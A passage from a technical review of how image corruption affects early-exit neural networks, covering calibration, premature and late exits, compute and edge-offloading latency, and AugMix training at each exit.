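A network that always uses its final classifier is at the far end of this trade-off. It cannot underthink, because no exit comes after the last one, so overthinking accounts for its whole gap to the oracle. On clean images, Kaya and colleagues measured this gap as 4 points on CIFAR-10, 13 on CIFAR-100 and 14 on Tiny ImageNet. The patience and nearest-neighbour rules approach this case as they become stricter, because they fall back on the final classifier. The confidence rule does not, because its fallback can still choose an early exit.

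### High confidence in wrong labels

Mehra and colleagues call poor calibration the primary cause of increased underthinking. They found that the root-mean-square calibration error was higher on corrupted images than on clean ones at every exit, for both networks and both datasets. If an early exit gives a wrong label a confidence of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8, the network stops before reaching the later exit that would have given the right label.

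A high calibration error can mean that an exit is either overconfident or underconfident. A classifier with 60% confidence and 90% accuracy has the same error as one with 90% confidence and 60% accuracy, but the first would hold images back unnecessarily and the second would release them too soon. The argument therefore depends on the direction of the error, and the evidence is mixed on whether corruption makes networks stop sooner.

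Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, found signs of premature stopping in a different task. They added Gaussian noise to photographs and had an early-exit model caption them. Four existing exit methods, all with thresholds set in advance, ran faster as the noise increased. From the weakest noise to the strongest, the speed of one method, JEI-DNN, rose from 1.58 to 1.74 times that of the full model. Its BLEU-4 score, which measures how many four-word sequences a caption shares with human-written captions, fell by 29%, while the full model's fell by 16%. The other three methods also lost a larger share of their score than the full model did.

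However, a faster run does not prove that the network stopped too early. Bajpai and Hanawal's own method, which adjusts its threshold during use, also ran faster with noise but lost about the same share of its score as the full model. They did not compute an oracle either, so underthinking cannot be separated from overthinking in these results.

In image classification, by contrast, *Early-exit deep neural networks for distorted images* reports that distortion lowers the confidence of the intermediate classifiers, so more images go on to later layers. Khazem (2026) describes the same effect on CIFAR-10-C in *SAFE-KD*, but gives no exit rates to support this.

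Corruption can lower a network's confidence and still cause more premature errors. Suppose 600 of 1,000 clean images pass a confidence threshold of 0.8 at the first exit and 95% of them are labelled correctly, which leaves 30 errors. After blurring, only 400 pass, but just 75% of those are labelled correctly, which leaves 100 errors. Fewer images leave at the first exit, but more than three times as many leave with a wrong label, because confidence has fallen less than accuracy. The wrongly labelled images that a later exit would have classified correctly are cases of underthinking.

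The results for the strongest blur in *Early-exit deep neural networks for distorted images* may be an example of stopping too early. At that level, intermediate classifiers trained on clean images let more images exit than classifiers trained on blurred images did, and they made many more mistakes. The clean-trained classifiers had been calibrated, but on clean images.

### Predictions that change between exits

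Mehra and colleagues measured inconsistency as the share of images that one exit classifies correctly and a later exit misclassifies. It was higher on corrupted images for both networks and both datasets, and they connect it with the rise in overthinking.

Inconsistency and overthinking are connected partly by definition. Every overthought image is classified correctly at one exit and incorrectly at a later one, so a network with no inconsistency could not overthink under any exit rule. Running every image to its final classifier would match the oracle. Inconsistency also limits how much overthinking is possible, but how close a rule comes to that limit depends on which exits it chooses.

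Corruption worsens a problem that early-exit networks already have on clean images, where a correct prediction can become wrong at a later exit. *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity* (Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that this happened to about 30% of ordinary CIFAR-100 images in an MSDNet. For about 25% of images, the probability of the true class fell by at least 50 percentage points. For one image, it was about 75% at the second exit, close to zero by the fourth, about 80% at the fifth and sixth, and close to zero again at the last. The network's average accuracy still rose at every exit.

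An exit rule could avoid the loss by stopping while the prediction is still right, but confidence at that point is often too low to trigger an exit. Kaya and colleagues examined clean Tiny ImageNet images that a VGG-16 first classified correctly and then got wrong. While the prediction was correct, its average confidence was about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for other correct predictions. A threshold of 0.6 or more, as in Mehra's experiments, would send most such images on to later exits, which can be confident and wrong. In a language model, Zhou and colleagues found that the error rate rose after the tenth layer even though the entropy of the predictions kept falling, which means the model became more confident.

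Kaya and colleagues suggest that later layers pick up fine details that distract from the main object. In their heat maps of one photograph, the first classifier relies on the overall shape of a banana, while the final classifier relies on its exposed tip and labels it an ice cream. Noise and compression add fine detail unrelated to the object, so the same explanation might apply to corrupted images, but the photographs they studied were clean.

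### Neighbours from the wrong class

The nearest-neighbour rule also stops too early more often on corrupted images, even though it does not use probabilities. It accepts a prediction when similar training images get the same prediction, which works only if images with similar features belong to the same class.

Mehra and colleagues found that corrupted images often land among training images of a wrong class. Suppose a noisy picture of a cat has 50 neighbours at exit 1, and 45 of them are dogs. If the exit labels the cat and those 45 neighbours "dog", agreement is 90%, but this reflects how similar the dogs are to one another and isn't evidence that the picture shows a dog. With a threshold of 0.8, the network still stops at exit 1, even if exit 4 would have recognised the cat.

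This explanation is based on two-dimensional plots of ResNet-56's features, which can distort distances. A more direct test would count how many of the underthought images' neighbours in the full feature space belong to the wrong class. Comparing this with the same count for images that the rule handles correctly would show whether the difference is large enough to explain the errors.

The three problems affect the rules differently:

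| Problem | Confidence rule | Patience rule | Nearest-neighbour rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence in a wrong label | Stops too early | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Correct predictions that later change | A later, confident exit can be wrong | Disagreement delays stopping, and later exits can agree on a wrong label | A later exit with enough agreement can be wrong |
| Features close to those of a wrong class | Can stop too early if the features also produce high confidence | Can stop too early if several exits make the same mistake | Stops too early |

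### Whether poor calibration causes the errors

Mehra and colleagues show that calibration error, underthinking and overthinking all increase on corrupted images. This is consistent with poor calibration causing the other two, but also with corruption damaging the features and that damage causing all three.

Poor calibration alone makes it hard to explain why underthinking increased with all three exit rules. The patience and nearest-neighbour rules compare only labels, so inflated probabilities cannot directly make them stop too early. In the worked example, a patience rule that needs two agreeing exits outputs ship, dog, frog and horse however accurate the probabilities are. Damaged features could account for the increase under all three rules, because they can produce confident mistakes, repeated mistakes and misleading neighbours.

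Poor calibration does not explain inconsistency either, although Mehra and colleagues say that it leads to inconsistency. One can change a classifier's calibration without changing its predictions by dividing all its class scores by the same positive number, called the temperature, before the softmax. The class with the highest score stays the same, so a network perfectly calibrated in this way would be just as inconsistent as before.

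Poor calibration could still harm the confidence rule. A good test would be to fit a temperature to each exit on labelled corrupted images, so that confidence matched accuracy as closely as possible, and then run the rule on other corrupted images with and without the correction. Changing only the temperatures would leave the predictions, the oracle's accuracy and the inconsistency the same, so any change in underthinking or overthinking would have to come from the confidence scores. Mehra and colleagues did not run this test.

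The comparison would have to be at equal compute, because a higher temperature lowers confidence and so acts much like a higher threshold. With two classes, the two changes are equivalent. A confidence above 0.8 means that the winning class has a score more than $\ln 4$ above the other. If the temperature is doubled from 1 to 2, the original difference must exceed $2 \ln 4 = \ln 16$, which is the same as raising the threshold from 0.8 to 16/17, or about 0.94. Raising the threshold did not close the gap in Mehra's experiments. Calibration could still do more, because it can adjust each exit by a different amount, while Mehra and colleagues describe a single threshold for the whole network.

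The closest existing experiment used clean images. In *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) calibrated the intermediate classifiers of an MSDNet on CIFAR-100, then deliberately miscalibrated them. Multiplying the temperatures by 3 made the classifiers underconfident, and multiplying them by 0.3 made them overconfident. The overconfident network gave a better trade-off between accuracy and compute than the calibrated one, which suggests that poor calibration is not harmful in itself.

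In their tests on three networks, ordinary calibration reduced the expected calibration error, averaged over the intermediate classifiers, from between 0.16 and 0.21 to 0.02. The table shows accuracy at three compute budgets before and after calibration.

| Network and clean dataset | 25% of full compute | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet, CIFAR-100 | 71.4% → 71.9% | 75.0% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 75.5% |
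| Small vision transformer, ImageNet | 39.7% → 39.4% | 71.0% → 72.0% | 80.2% → 80.3% |
| EfficientNet-B2, ImageNet | 34.0% → 33.7% | 62.2% → 63.0% | 76.9% → 77.5% |

Removing most of the calibration error changed accuracy by no more than one point, and sometimes lowered it. Calibration could matter more on corrupted images, where confidence errors are larger, but these results give little reason to expect it to close a 12-point gap.

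Kubaty and colleagues explain why good calibration is not enough for deciding when to exit. A calibrated confidence of 0.6 means that the current prediction has a 60% chance of being right, but the decision to continue should also depend on whether a later exit is likely to do better. A later exit may do better on a slightly blurred cat but not on a cat obscured by fog, yet a threshold leads to the same decision for both if their confidence at exit 1 is the same. This distinction matters more under corruption because the share of images that no exit of Mehra's ResNet-56 can classify correctly rises from 3.7% on clean CIFAR-10 to 19.9% on CIFAR-10-C.

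Two remedies that Mehra and colleagues tried also bear on the causal claim. Training with AugMix, a method that mixes several altered versions of each image, reduced calibration error, underthinking and overthinking. But it also made the classifiers more accurate and consistent, so the improvement cannot be credited to calibration. They also adapted the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale features using averages from the training data, to the corrupted images. This raised accuracy by about 10 points and slightly reduced calibration error, while underthinking rose slightly and overthinking stayed the same. The changes in calibration error and underthinking were small, but their explanation predicts that underthinking would fall.

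Recalibration may still be useful for other reasons, such as making a threshold easier to interpret, but it has to stay accurate on the images the network receives in use. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) acknowledges that both its own method, which sets exits using held-out validation data, and temperature scaling handle unfamiliar data poorly.

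## What corruption does to the compute savings

A layer does the same amount of arithmetic on a blurred image as on a sharp one, so the compute needed to reach each exit is fixed. Corruption can change an early-exit network's average compute only by changing which exits images take.

### Expected cost

The expected cost of classifying an image is the share of images that stop at each exit times the cost of reaching that exit, added up over all the exits:

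$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] = \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\,c_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the share of images that stop at exit $k$, and $c_k$ is the compute needed to run the network up to that exit, as a fraction of the compute for the full network. Suppose a network has three exits, at 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 of the full compute. The table shows its expected compute for clean images and for two possible cases with corrupted images.

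| Images | Stop at exit 1 (0.3) | Stop at exit 2 (0.6) | Stop at exit 3 (1.0) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.48 |
| Corrupted, with lower confidence | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.725 |
| Corrupted, with confidence still high | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.48 |

For clean images, the sum is $0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.15 \times 1.0 = 0.48$, so the network saves 52% of the computation. If corruption lowers confidence, fewer images pass the threshold early and the saving shrinks to 27.5%. If confidence stays high, the network still saves 52%, but its accuracy falls because the early classifiers output more wrong labels.

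The accuracy lost by stopping early is the difference between the network's accuracy on corrupted images and the accuracy it would have if it ran all of them through to the final classifier. Suppose exit 1 correctly labels 70% of the corrupted images that stop there, and the final classifier would correctly label 80% of the same images. Exit 1 then mislabels 30 of every 100, and the final classifier would mislabel 20, so stopping early adds 10 errors per 100 images.

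### Measurements with a fixed threshold

In *AdaEE* (2023), Pacheco, Shifrin and colleagues tested what happens to the exits when the threshold stays the same and the images get worse. They trained a MobileNetV2 with one intermediate classifier on Caltech-256, set the threshold to 0.8, and applied Gaussian blur to the test images. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and its strength is the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the weights. Their filter was 5 pixels wide at $\sigma = 1$ and 13 pixels wide at $\sigma = 3$, the strongest blur they used.

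As the blur increased, the network saved less compute because fewer images exited early, and its overall accuracy also fell. The results are plotted without exact values, but early exits and accuracy both fell most between $\sigma = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$. This is partly because the levels below 1 were closer together (0, 0.5 and 0.8), but the drops were smaller from 2 to 3, a step of the same size.

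A similar network kept its compute savings under Gaussian noise. In *I-SplitEE*, Bajpai, Jaiswal and Hanawal (2024) also trained a MobileNetV2 on Caltech-256, but they used six intermediate classifiers, a threshold of 0.6, and noise instead of blur. One of their baselines was an ordinary early-exit network that ran entirely on the local device. The table compares this baseline with running every image to the final layer. The noise strength, $\sigma$, is not comparable with the blur levels.

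| Noise ($\sigma$) | Accuracy at the final layer | Accuracy with early exits | Points lost by exiting early | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.5% | 73.2% | 5.3 | 39.2% |
| 0.5 | 75.2% | 66.1% | 9.1 | 38.5% |
| 1 | 71.6% | 61.7% | 9.9 | 38.5% |
| 1.5 | 69.8% | 59.3% | 10.5 | 38.8% |
| 2 | 67.8% | 57.7% | 10.1 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 64.1% | 53.3% | 10.8 | 37.8% |

Noise barely changed the compute saving, but it doubled the accuracy lost by exiting early. Most of that increase came with the weakest noise. From clean images to the strongest noise, accuracy fell by 19.9 points with early exits and by 14.4 points at the final layer, so early exiting accounts for the remaining 5.5 points.

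Bajpai and colleagues calculate compute from the number of layers, not measured time, and they do not report how many images left at each exit. The average could stay stable even if some images left earlier and others later.

The two experiments differ in the corruption, the threshold and the number of exits. Neither paper varied these factors one at a time, so any of them could explain why only one network kept its compute savings. A threshold of 0.6 is easier to pass than 0.8, so confidence can fall further before an image has to continue to later layers. Six intermediate classifiers also give an image more chances to exit early.

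### How a network can stop later and still stop too early

The finding that exit rules stop too early on corrupted images is consistent with lower confidence on those images. A corrupted image can exit later than its clean version would and still exit too early, because it may also need a deeper classifier to be labelled correctly.

In the earlier example with 1,000 images, blur cut the number leaving at exit 1 from 600 to 400 but raised the errors there from 30 to 100. If 25% of the images still leave at exit 2 and 35% now reach exit 3, the expected compute per image rises from 0.48 to 0.62.

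Average confidence is a poor guide to the images that pass a threshold, because only those with the highest confidence pass. *AdaEE* reports that confidence at the intermediate classifier varied widely even among images with the same amount of blur. Some badly blurred images can therefore pass a threshold of 0.8 even when the typical one does not.

The paper suggests raising the exit threshold when the blur is strong. The early exits would then return fewer wrong labels, but more images would go through the whole network, so recovering some of the lost accuracy would reduce the compute savings.

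Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how much more accurate the later classifiers are. For an ordinary multi-exit network on CIFAR-10-C at medium severity, Khazem reports a mean corruption error of 35.4 at the first exit and 22.1 at the last. If these are plain error rates, as is usual for CIFAR, sending every image to the last exit instead of the first would prevent about 13 errors per 100 images. On such a network, lower confidence is partly useful because it sends images to a classifier that is more likely to be right. The extra computation is wasted only on images that the later classifiers also get wrong.

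### The compute needed to match the final classifier

Corruption changes both how many images pass the threshold and how much accuracy the network can get for a given amount of compute. A measurement at one threshold mixes these two effects. Plotting accuracy against compute over a range of thresholds separates them, because a change in confidence alone moves each threshold to a different point on the same curve, while a worse trade-off lowers the curve.

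Mehra and colleagues found from their curves that early exiting needed more computation to match the final classifier's accuracy on corrupted images than on clean ones, but still less than running the whole network.

The final classifier is also much less accurate on corrupted images, so the early-exit network needed more computation to reach a worse result. It probably needed more because corruption widens the accuracy gap between the early classifiers and the final one, as it did in the I-SplitEE experiment. More images then have to pass through the later layers to make up the difference.

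An engineer could therefore lower the threshold until average compute fell to its level on clean images, but the network would no longer match its own final classifier. Mehra and colleagues pool the 15 corruption types in these curves, so the size of the effect for fog or noise alone is unknown.

### Edge offloading

A late exit often causes a much longer delay when the neural network is split between two machines. In edge offloading, a local device such as a phone or camera (the edge device) runs the first layers and their intermediate classifiers. If none of these classifiers is confident enough, the device sends the features to a server, which runs the remaining layers. The transmission then adds to the delay from the extra computation.

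If every image runs through all the local layers, and a share $s$ of them stops there, the average time per image is

$$T = t_{\text{local}} + (1-s)\,(t_{\text{send}} + t_{\text{server}})$$

Suppose the local layers take 50 milliseconds, and sending the features and finishing on the server takes another 400. If 40% of images stop locally, the average time is 290 milliseconds. If blur reduces that share to 20%, the average rises to 370 milliseconds, and at 5% it is 430. If sending the original image straight to the server also takes 400 milliseconds, the split network is faster on average only when more than 12.5% of images stop locally, because the rest take 450 milliseconds each.

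Bajpai and colleagues include this penalty in their formula for resource use as a fixed amount for each image sent. They count 0.1 for each of the network's 20 layers and up to 1.0 for a transfer, so at the highest setting one transfer counts as much as ten layers.

Pacheco and Couto measured the effect of blur on time in *Introduzindo a qualidade de imagem como uma nova condição de particionamento* (2020). They trained a SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, to tell cats from dogs and used a Raspberry Pi as the local device. The network had one intermediate classifier near its start and used the entropy rule. They measured processing times on real machines but simulated the connection to the server.

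With a 3G connection and a server in Russia, sharp images took up to 469 milliseconds (35%) less than heavily blurred ones, and lightly blurred images took up to 228 milliseconds (17%) less. These figures imply averages of about 0.86 seconds for sharp images, 1.10 for lightly blurred ones and 1.33 for heavily blurred ones. Heavily blurred images still went to the server at thresholds where some moderately blurred ones stopped on the device.

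The best place to split the network also depended on the blur. When Pacheco and Couto put more layers on the Raspberry Pi, sending a blurred image straight to the server was sometimes faster than trying the local exit first. At one such split, going straight to the server was faster for light and moderate blur at entropy thresholds up to 0.3, but for sharp images only up to 0.15. The comparison is slightly uneven because the server-only option used AlexNet, a larger and more accurate network.

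Each failed exit adds more delay when the server is farther away. In *Early-exit deep neural networks for distorted images*, a round trip from the local machine in Rio de Janeiro took 12 milliseconds to a server in São Paulo, 182 to one in Northern California and 213 to one in Paris. The average time to classify an image could be under 0.3 seconds with the São Paulo server and over 3 seconds with the Paris server.

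However, a faster response does not always mean the network is working well. Under the strongest blur in the same study, classifiers trained on clean images could make the network faster than those trained on blurred images, because more images exited locally, many with the wrong label.

### A test with a Jetson Nano and a cloud server

The most complete test of early exits with edge offloading on blurred images is the 2024 study by Pacheco and colleagues in the *ITU Journal*. They compared three systems, all based on MobileNetV2 and trained on Caltech-256:

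- an ordinary network that ran entirely on a cloud server
- an early-exit network with three intermediate classifiers on the local device and the remaining layers on the server
- an ensemble, which used the same network but averaged the outputs of the three intermediate classifiers before deciding whether to stop

The ensemble gave more weight to classifiers that had been more accurate on validation images. It always ran all three of them, so it could not stop at the first or second. The average excluded the final classifier because it was on the server.

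The local device in Rio de Janeiro was a Jetson Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor. The server was in São Paulo, the nearest available location, and a round trip between them took about 12 milliseconds. The researchers tested ten levels of Gaussian blur from $\sigma = 0$ to $\sigma = 1.8$, with confidence thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9. They calibrated the networks but did not train them on blurred images.

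All three systems became less accurate as the blur increased. The early-exit network and the ensemble were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network up to $\sigma = 0.2$, and about as accurate or slightly worse with stronger blur. The study gives these results only as curves. An earlier version, *Redes Neurais Profundas com Saídas Antecipadas para Imagens com Distorção* (2023), plots them on an axis from 65% to 80%, roughly the range of the three systems' accuracy.

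The ensemble was slightly more accurate than the early-exit network, but it sent more images to the server, so some of its advantage may come from using the final classifier more often.

With a threshold of 0.8 and a blur of $\sigma = 1$, at least 20% of images exited on the Jetson Nano in both early-exit systems. Most images went to the server even when sharp, since the scale of the plots ends at 40%. Computation rose slightly with blur but stayed below that of the ordinary network. The plots run from about 240 to 300 million operations per image, so the largest saving was roughly a fifth.

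Both early-exit systems were much faster than the ordinary network at every blur level tested, with average times on a scale of about 0.5 to 2 seconds. Pacheco and colleagues attribute this to the images that never left the device. But if only 20% of images exit on the device and the rest take as long as before, the average time can fall by at most 20%. A larger reduction would also require faster transfers, for example because the features are smaller than the original image. Pacheco and colleagues do not separate the two effects.

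The ensemble took only slightly longer than the early-exit network, even though it needed more operations. The 2023 version attributes this to the speed of the Jetson Nano and says the time difference could be larger on a weaker device.

**Missed deadlines.** The study divides the test images into batches and counts a deadline as missed if a batch is too slow on average or if its accuracy is below a required level. A batch can therefore "miss its deadline" by being inaccurate, however quickly it finishes. The results for two accuracy requirements were:

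| Required accuracy | Blur and deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $\sigma = 1$, 250 milliseconds or less | All three systems missed every deadline |
| 80% | Longer deadlines | The early-exit systems began to meet some, while the ordinary network still missed them all |
| 83% | $\sigma = 1.5$, any deadline | All three systems missed every deadline because accuracy was too low |

With the 83% requirement and less blur, the ensemble did slightly better than the early-exit network. Early exits therefore had an advantage only when the images were still clear enough to classify, and at $\sigma = 1.5$ no amount of extra time helped.

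Pacheco and colleagues also counted the batches that missed the accuracy requirement, regardless of time, and the ordinary network missed it clearly less often than either early-exit system. This is consistent with the small gaps in average accuracy, because a small gap near the required level can affect many batches. If batch accuracy were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, a system averaging 81% would miss an 80% requirement in 37% of batches, and one averaging 79% would miss it in 63%.

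Another limitation is that the ordinary network ran only on the server, so the comparison combines the effect of early exits with the effect of computing locally. MobileNetV2 was designed for small devices, and running all of it on the Jetson Nano would have avoided the connection to the server for every image, blurred or not. The study gives no time for that option, so it is unclear how much of the speed-up needed early exits.

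## Training intermediate classifiers to withstand corruption

Most of the networks in the tests so far were trained only on clean images. Adding blur and noise to the training images mostly helps with those corruptions, and an engineer cannot list in advance everything that might happen to a camera. AugMix, a training method from Hendrycks and colleagues, instead alters images in ways that don't resemble the test corruptions. They designed it for ordinary networks with a single classifier, and Mehra and colleagues later applied it to early exits.

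### How AugMix alters an image

AugMix makes each altered image from an original in four steps:

1. It assembles three chains of simple operations, such as rotating the image, shifting it sideways or reducing the number of colour levels. Each chain has one to three operations, chosen at random.
2. It runs a copy of the original through each chain.
3. It averages the three results pixel by pixel, using random weights that add up to 1.
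4. It blends this average with the original in a random proportion.

In symbols, with $g_i$ for chain $i$, $w_i$ for its weight and $m$ for the share of the original in the final blend:

$$x_{\text{aug}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,g_i(x)$$

By default, every combination of weights is equally likely, and so is every value of $m$ between 0 and 1. If the three chains change a pixel's brightness from 100 to 120, 80 and 200, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an average of 124. If $m$ is 0.6, the pixel's final brightness is $0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times 124$, or about 110.

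Averaging the outputs of short chains of operations and blending them with the original image adds variety while keeping the object recognisable. A single long chain can distort a photograph until it no longer looks realistic.

Hendrycks and colleagues left out every operation that overlaps with the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, including changes of contrast, brightness and sharpness, and added no noise or blur. The benchmark's corruptions are therefore new to the network at test time.

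### The consistency term

For each training image $x$ with label $y$, AugMix generates two altered versions. The network classifies all three images, which gives three sets of class probabilities: $p$ for the original, and $p'$ and $p''$ for the altered versions. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p, p', p'')$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on the original image. The second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three predictions are from one another, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. To compute it, let $M = (p + p' + p'')/3$ be the average prediction. Then

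$$\mathrm{JS}(p, p', p'') = \tfrac{1}{3}\bigl(\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,M] + \mathrm{KL}[p'\,\|\,M] + \mathrm{KL}[p''\,\|\,M]\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,M] = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{M_c}$$

The divergence is zero when the three predictions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the network gives the original image a 0.9 probability of being a cat and 0.1 of being a dog. If it gives both altered versions 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.05. If it gives them 0.3 and 0.7, changing the predicted class to dog, the divergence is about 0.18.

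The consistency term does not use the label, so it is also zero when all three predictions are identical but wrong. The cross-entropy term pulls the prediction for the original image towards the correct class, and the consistency term pulls the other two predictions towards that one.

### Results on ordinary networks

In the original 2019 results, AugMix cut the error of a ResNeXt, a variant of ResNet, on CIFAR-10-C from 27.5% to 10.9%. The gain was smaller on full-size photographs, where a ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C fell from 80.6% to 68.4%.

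In tests on a Wide ResNet, mixing images without the consistency term gave most of the method's gain on CIFAR-10-C. The error was 26.9% with ordinary training, 13.1% with mixed images alone, and 11.2% with both. The consistency term contributed more on CIFAR-100-C, where it lowered the error from 39.8% to 35.9%.

An early-exit network also needs reliable confidence scores, and methods that improve accuracy on corrupted images do not always provide them. The table gives results from Hendrycks and colleagues, averaged over four architectures, with the root-mean-square calibration error in percentage points. Mixup trains on blends of two images, and adversarial training uses images altered to fool the network.

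| Training method | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Calibration error on CIFAR-10 | Calibration error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.4% | 29.0% | 5.7 | 23.0 |
| Mixup | 5.2% | 23.5% | 13.9 | 11.4 |
| Adversarial | 17.3% | 27.2% | 11.0 | 11.9 |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% | 3.6 | 8.5 |

Mixup lowers the error on corrupted images but more than doubles the calibration error on clean ones, which could make an exit threshold unreliable even without corruption. AugMix has the lowest calibration error on both clean and corrupted images, but that error still more than doubles under corruption, so a threshold chosen on clean images remains somewhat unreliable.

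### AugMix at every exit

Mehra and colleagues add the consistency term to the loss of every exit and train the whole network jointly. They describe this in words. In the notation of the joint loss, it amounts to

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\Bigl[-\log p_k(y_n \mid x_n) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_k', p_k'')\Bigr]$$

where $p_k$, $p_k'$ and $p_k''$ are the predictions of exit $k$ for the original image and its two altered versions. Whether the weights $w_k$ apply to the consistency term as well is an assumption here, because the paper does not specify it. Training takes more computation, since each image passes through the network in three versions, but classifying an image afterwards costs the same as before.

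Accuracy and consistency rose, and calibration error, underthinking and overthinking fell, with both VGG-16 and ResNet-56 and on both CIFAR datasets. Calibration also improved on clean images. On corrupted images, accuracy rose for the oracle as well as for the realistic rules. The results appear only as curves, so the exact size of each improvement is not available.

Greater accuracy is a likely reason for the improvement in consistency between exits. A correct prediction can be lost only if a later exit is wrong, so more accurate exits leave fewer chances to lose one. The loss does not directly require this consistency, because its Jensen-Shannon term compares three versions of an image at the same exit. The term can be zero at every exit even if exit 2 labels all three "cat" and exit 5 labels all three "dog".

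The gap between the realistic rules and the oracle also narrowed, though it remained wider than on clean images. This is limited evidence of better exit decisions, because a large rise in accuracy shrinks the gap even if the rule is no better at choosing exits. The average error with AugMix in the table above is 12.5%, and a rule with that error cannot trail the oracle by more than 12.5 points. In the earlier example for ResNet-56 without AugMix, the gap alone was 12.4 points.

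A fairer measure is the share of a rule's errors that the oracle would avoid. In that example, the rule was wrong on 32.3% of images and the oracle would have corrected 12.4 points of that, or 38% of the errors. If AugMix lowered this share, better exit decisions could fix a smaller proportion of the remaining errors. Mehra and colleagues do not report this share.

### Whether robustness reaches the exits unaided

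Mehra and colleagues trained the main network and the exits together and applied AugMix to all of them. They did not test a version in which only the main network was trained with AugMix. Their results therefore do not show whether exits would be robust if they were added to an AugMix-trained network without retraining it.

The closest evidence suggests that the earliest exits would gain little. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes at several depths of a ResNet-50 and compared their accuracy on clean and corrupted images. AugMix considerably narrowed the accuracy gap at layers 40 and 49 but hardly changed it at layers 1 and 10. Mixup and a more elaborate training recipe produced the same pattern.

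This network had a classifier only at the end, so the AugMix loss had to pass through all the later layers to reach the first ones. A consistency term at an early exit would act on the first layers much more directly, which is a reason to apply AugMix at every exit, as Mehra and colleagues do. However, the evidence is indirect. Yang and colleagues do not specify whether they fitted the probes to clean or altered images, and the difference between clean and corrupted accuracy does not show how accurate a probe is. A probe that scores 20% on clean images and 12% on corrupted ones has a smaller difference than one that scores 75% and 60%, but is far less accurate on both.

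Yang and colleagues also found that the first layers of a ResNet-18 responded more similarly to clean and corrupted images early in training than at the end. They propose freezing these layers after the first part of training while the later layers continue to learn. Freezing raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%. Combined with AugMix, it lowered the mCE from 71.7% to 70.8%.

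Freezing the first layers may not suit an early-exit network. In tests that froze the first layers of a ResNet-18 at different times, starting at epoch 0, before any training, the benefit declined slightly with later freezing. Taken literally, this means the final classifier was at least as robust with untrained first layers as with layers frozen later, which fits poorly with the idea that these layers first learn robust features and then lose them. A final classifier has many trained layers beneath it to make up for untrained ones, but a classifier 15% of the way through the network has very few.

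A direct test would train two versions of the same main network, one with AugMix and one without, and freeze both. It would then fit two sets of exits to each, again with and without AugMix:

| Main network | Exits | What the combination measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Ordinary training | The baseline |
| AugMix | Ordinary training | How much robustness reaches the exits unaided |
| Ordinary training | AugMix | How much the exits can gain from ordinary features |
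| AugMix | AugMix | Whether the two gains add up |

The comparison should report each exit's accuracy separately, on clean and corrupted images, because the oracle's accuracy would not reveal a failure at the first exits. If training the main network with AugMix made the exit at 15% no more accurate on CIFAR-10-C than the baseline, the main network's robustness would not have transferred to that exit. Training a network jointly, with the consistency term only at the final exit, would test whether robustness transfers when the main network is not frozen.

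### Joint and staged training

The order in which the parts of an early-exit network are trained could also affect its robustness. Kubaty and colleagues compared training methods but ran no corruption tests, so their results can only hint at the effect on robustness.

One of their experiments resembles adding exits to an existing network. They took a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet and adapted it to CIFAR-100 in three ways. The table shows its accuracy at four compute budgets.

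| Training method | 35% of full compute | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint (main network first, then exits alone) | 28.5% | 55.6% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Joint (everything together) | 73.2% | 85.4% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| Mixed (main network first, then everything) | 73.4% | 85.7% | 88.1% | 88.2% |

With a frozen main network, accuracy at the smallest budget is 45 points lower than with joint training, even on clean images. Early exits on a frozen network may therefore be too inaccurate to be useful, however robust the network is. The frozen versions in the experiment proposed above should be compared with each other, because comparing them with a jointly trained network would mix the effect of AugMix with the effect of freezing.

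Larger exits can recover part of the lost accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, replacing a one-layer exit with a two-layer one raised the accuracy of a frozen vision transformer by up to 7.6 points at a quarter of the full compute. With mixed training, larger exits gave little or no benefit.

Kubaty and colleagues also examined which exits most influence the shared layers during training by comparing each exit's gradient with the overall gradient. The middle exits' gradients were the most similar to the overall gradient in joint training, while the last exit's was the most similar in mixed training. Mixed training also produced weights similar to those of an ordinary network, while joint training led to a different solution.

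Findings about AugMix on ordinary networks may therefore apply better to mixed training than to joint training. If so, the weak effect that Yang and colleagues found in early layers could persist, and the early exits would need their own consistency terms. Neither paper tested this. An experiment could use AugMix in the first stage of mixed training, the second or both, and test each exit on corrupted images. It would also take less compute than the same experiment with joint training, because a ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet needed about 1,170 passes through the training data with mixed training and 1,610 with joint training.

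### Expert branches

The blur-trained classifiers in *Early-exit deep neural networks for distorted images* are expert branches. They come from a kind of disjoint training in which each set of classifiers learns to handle one type of distortion.

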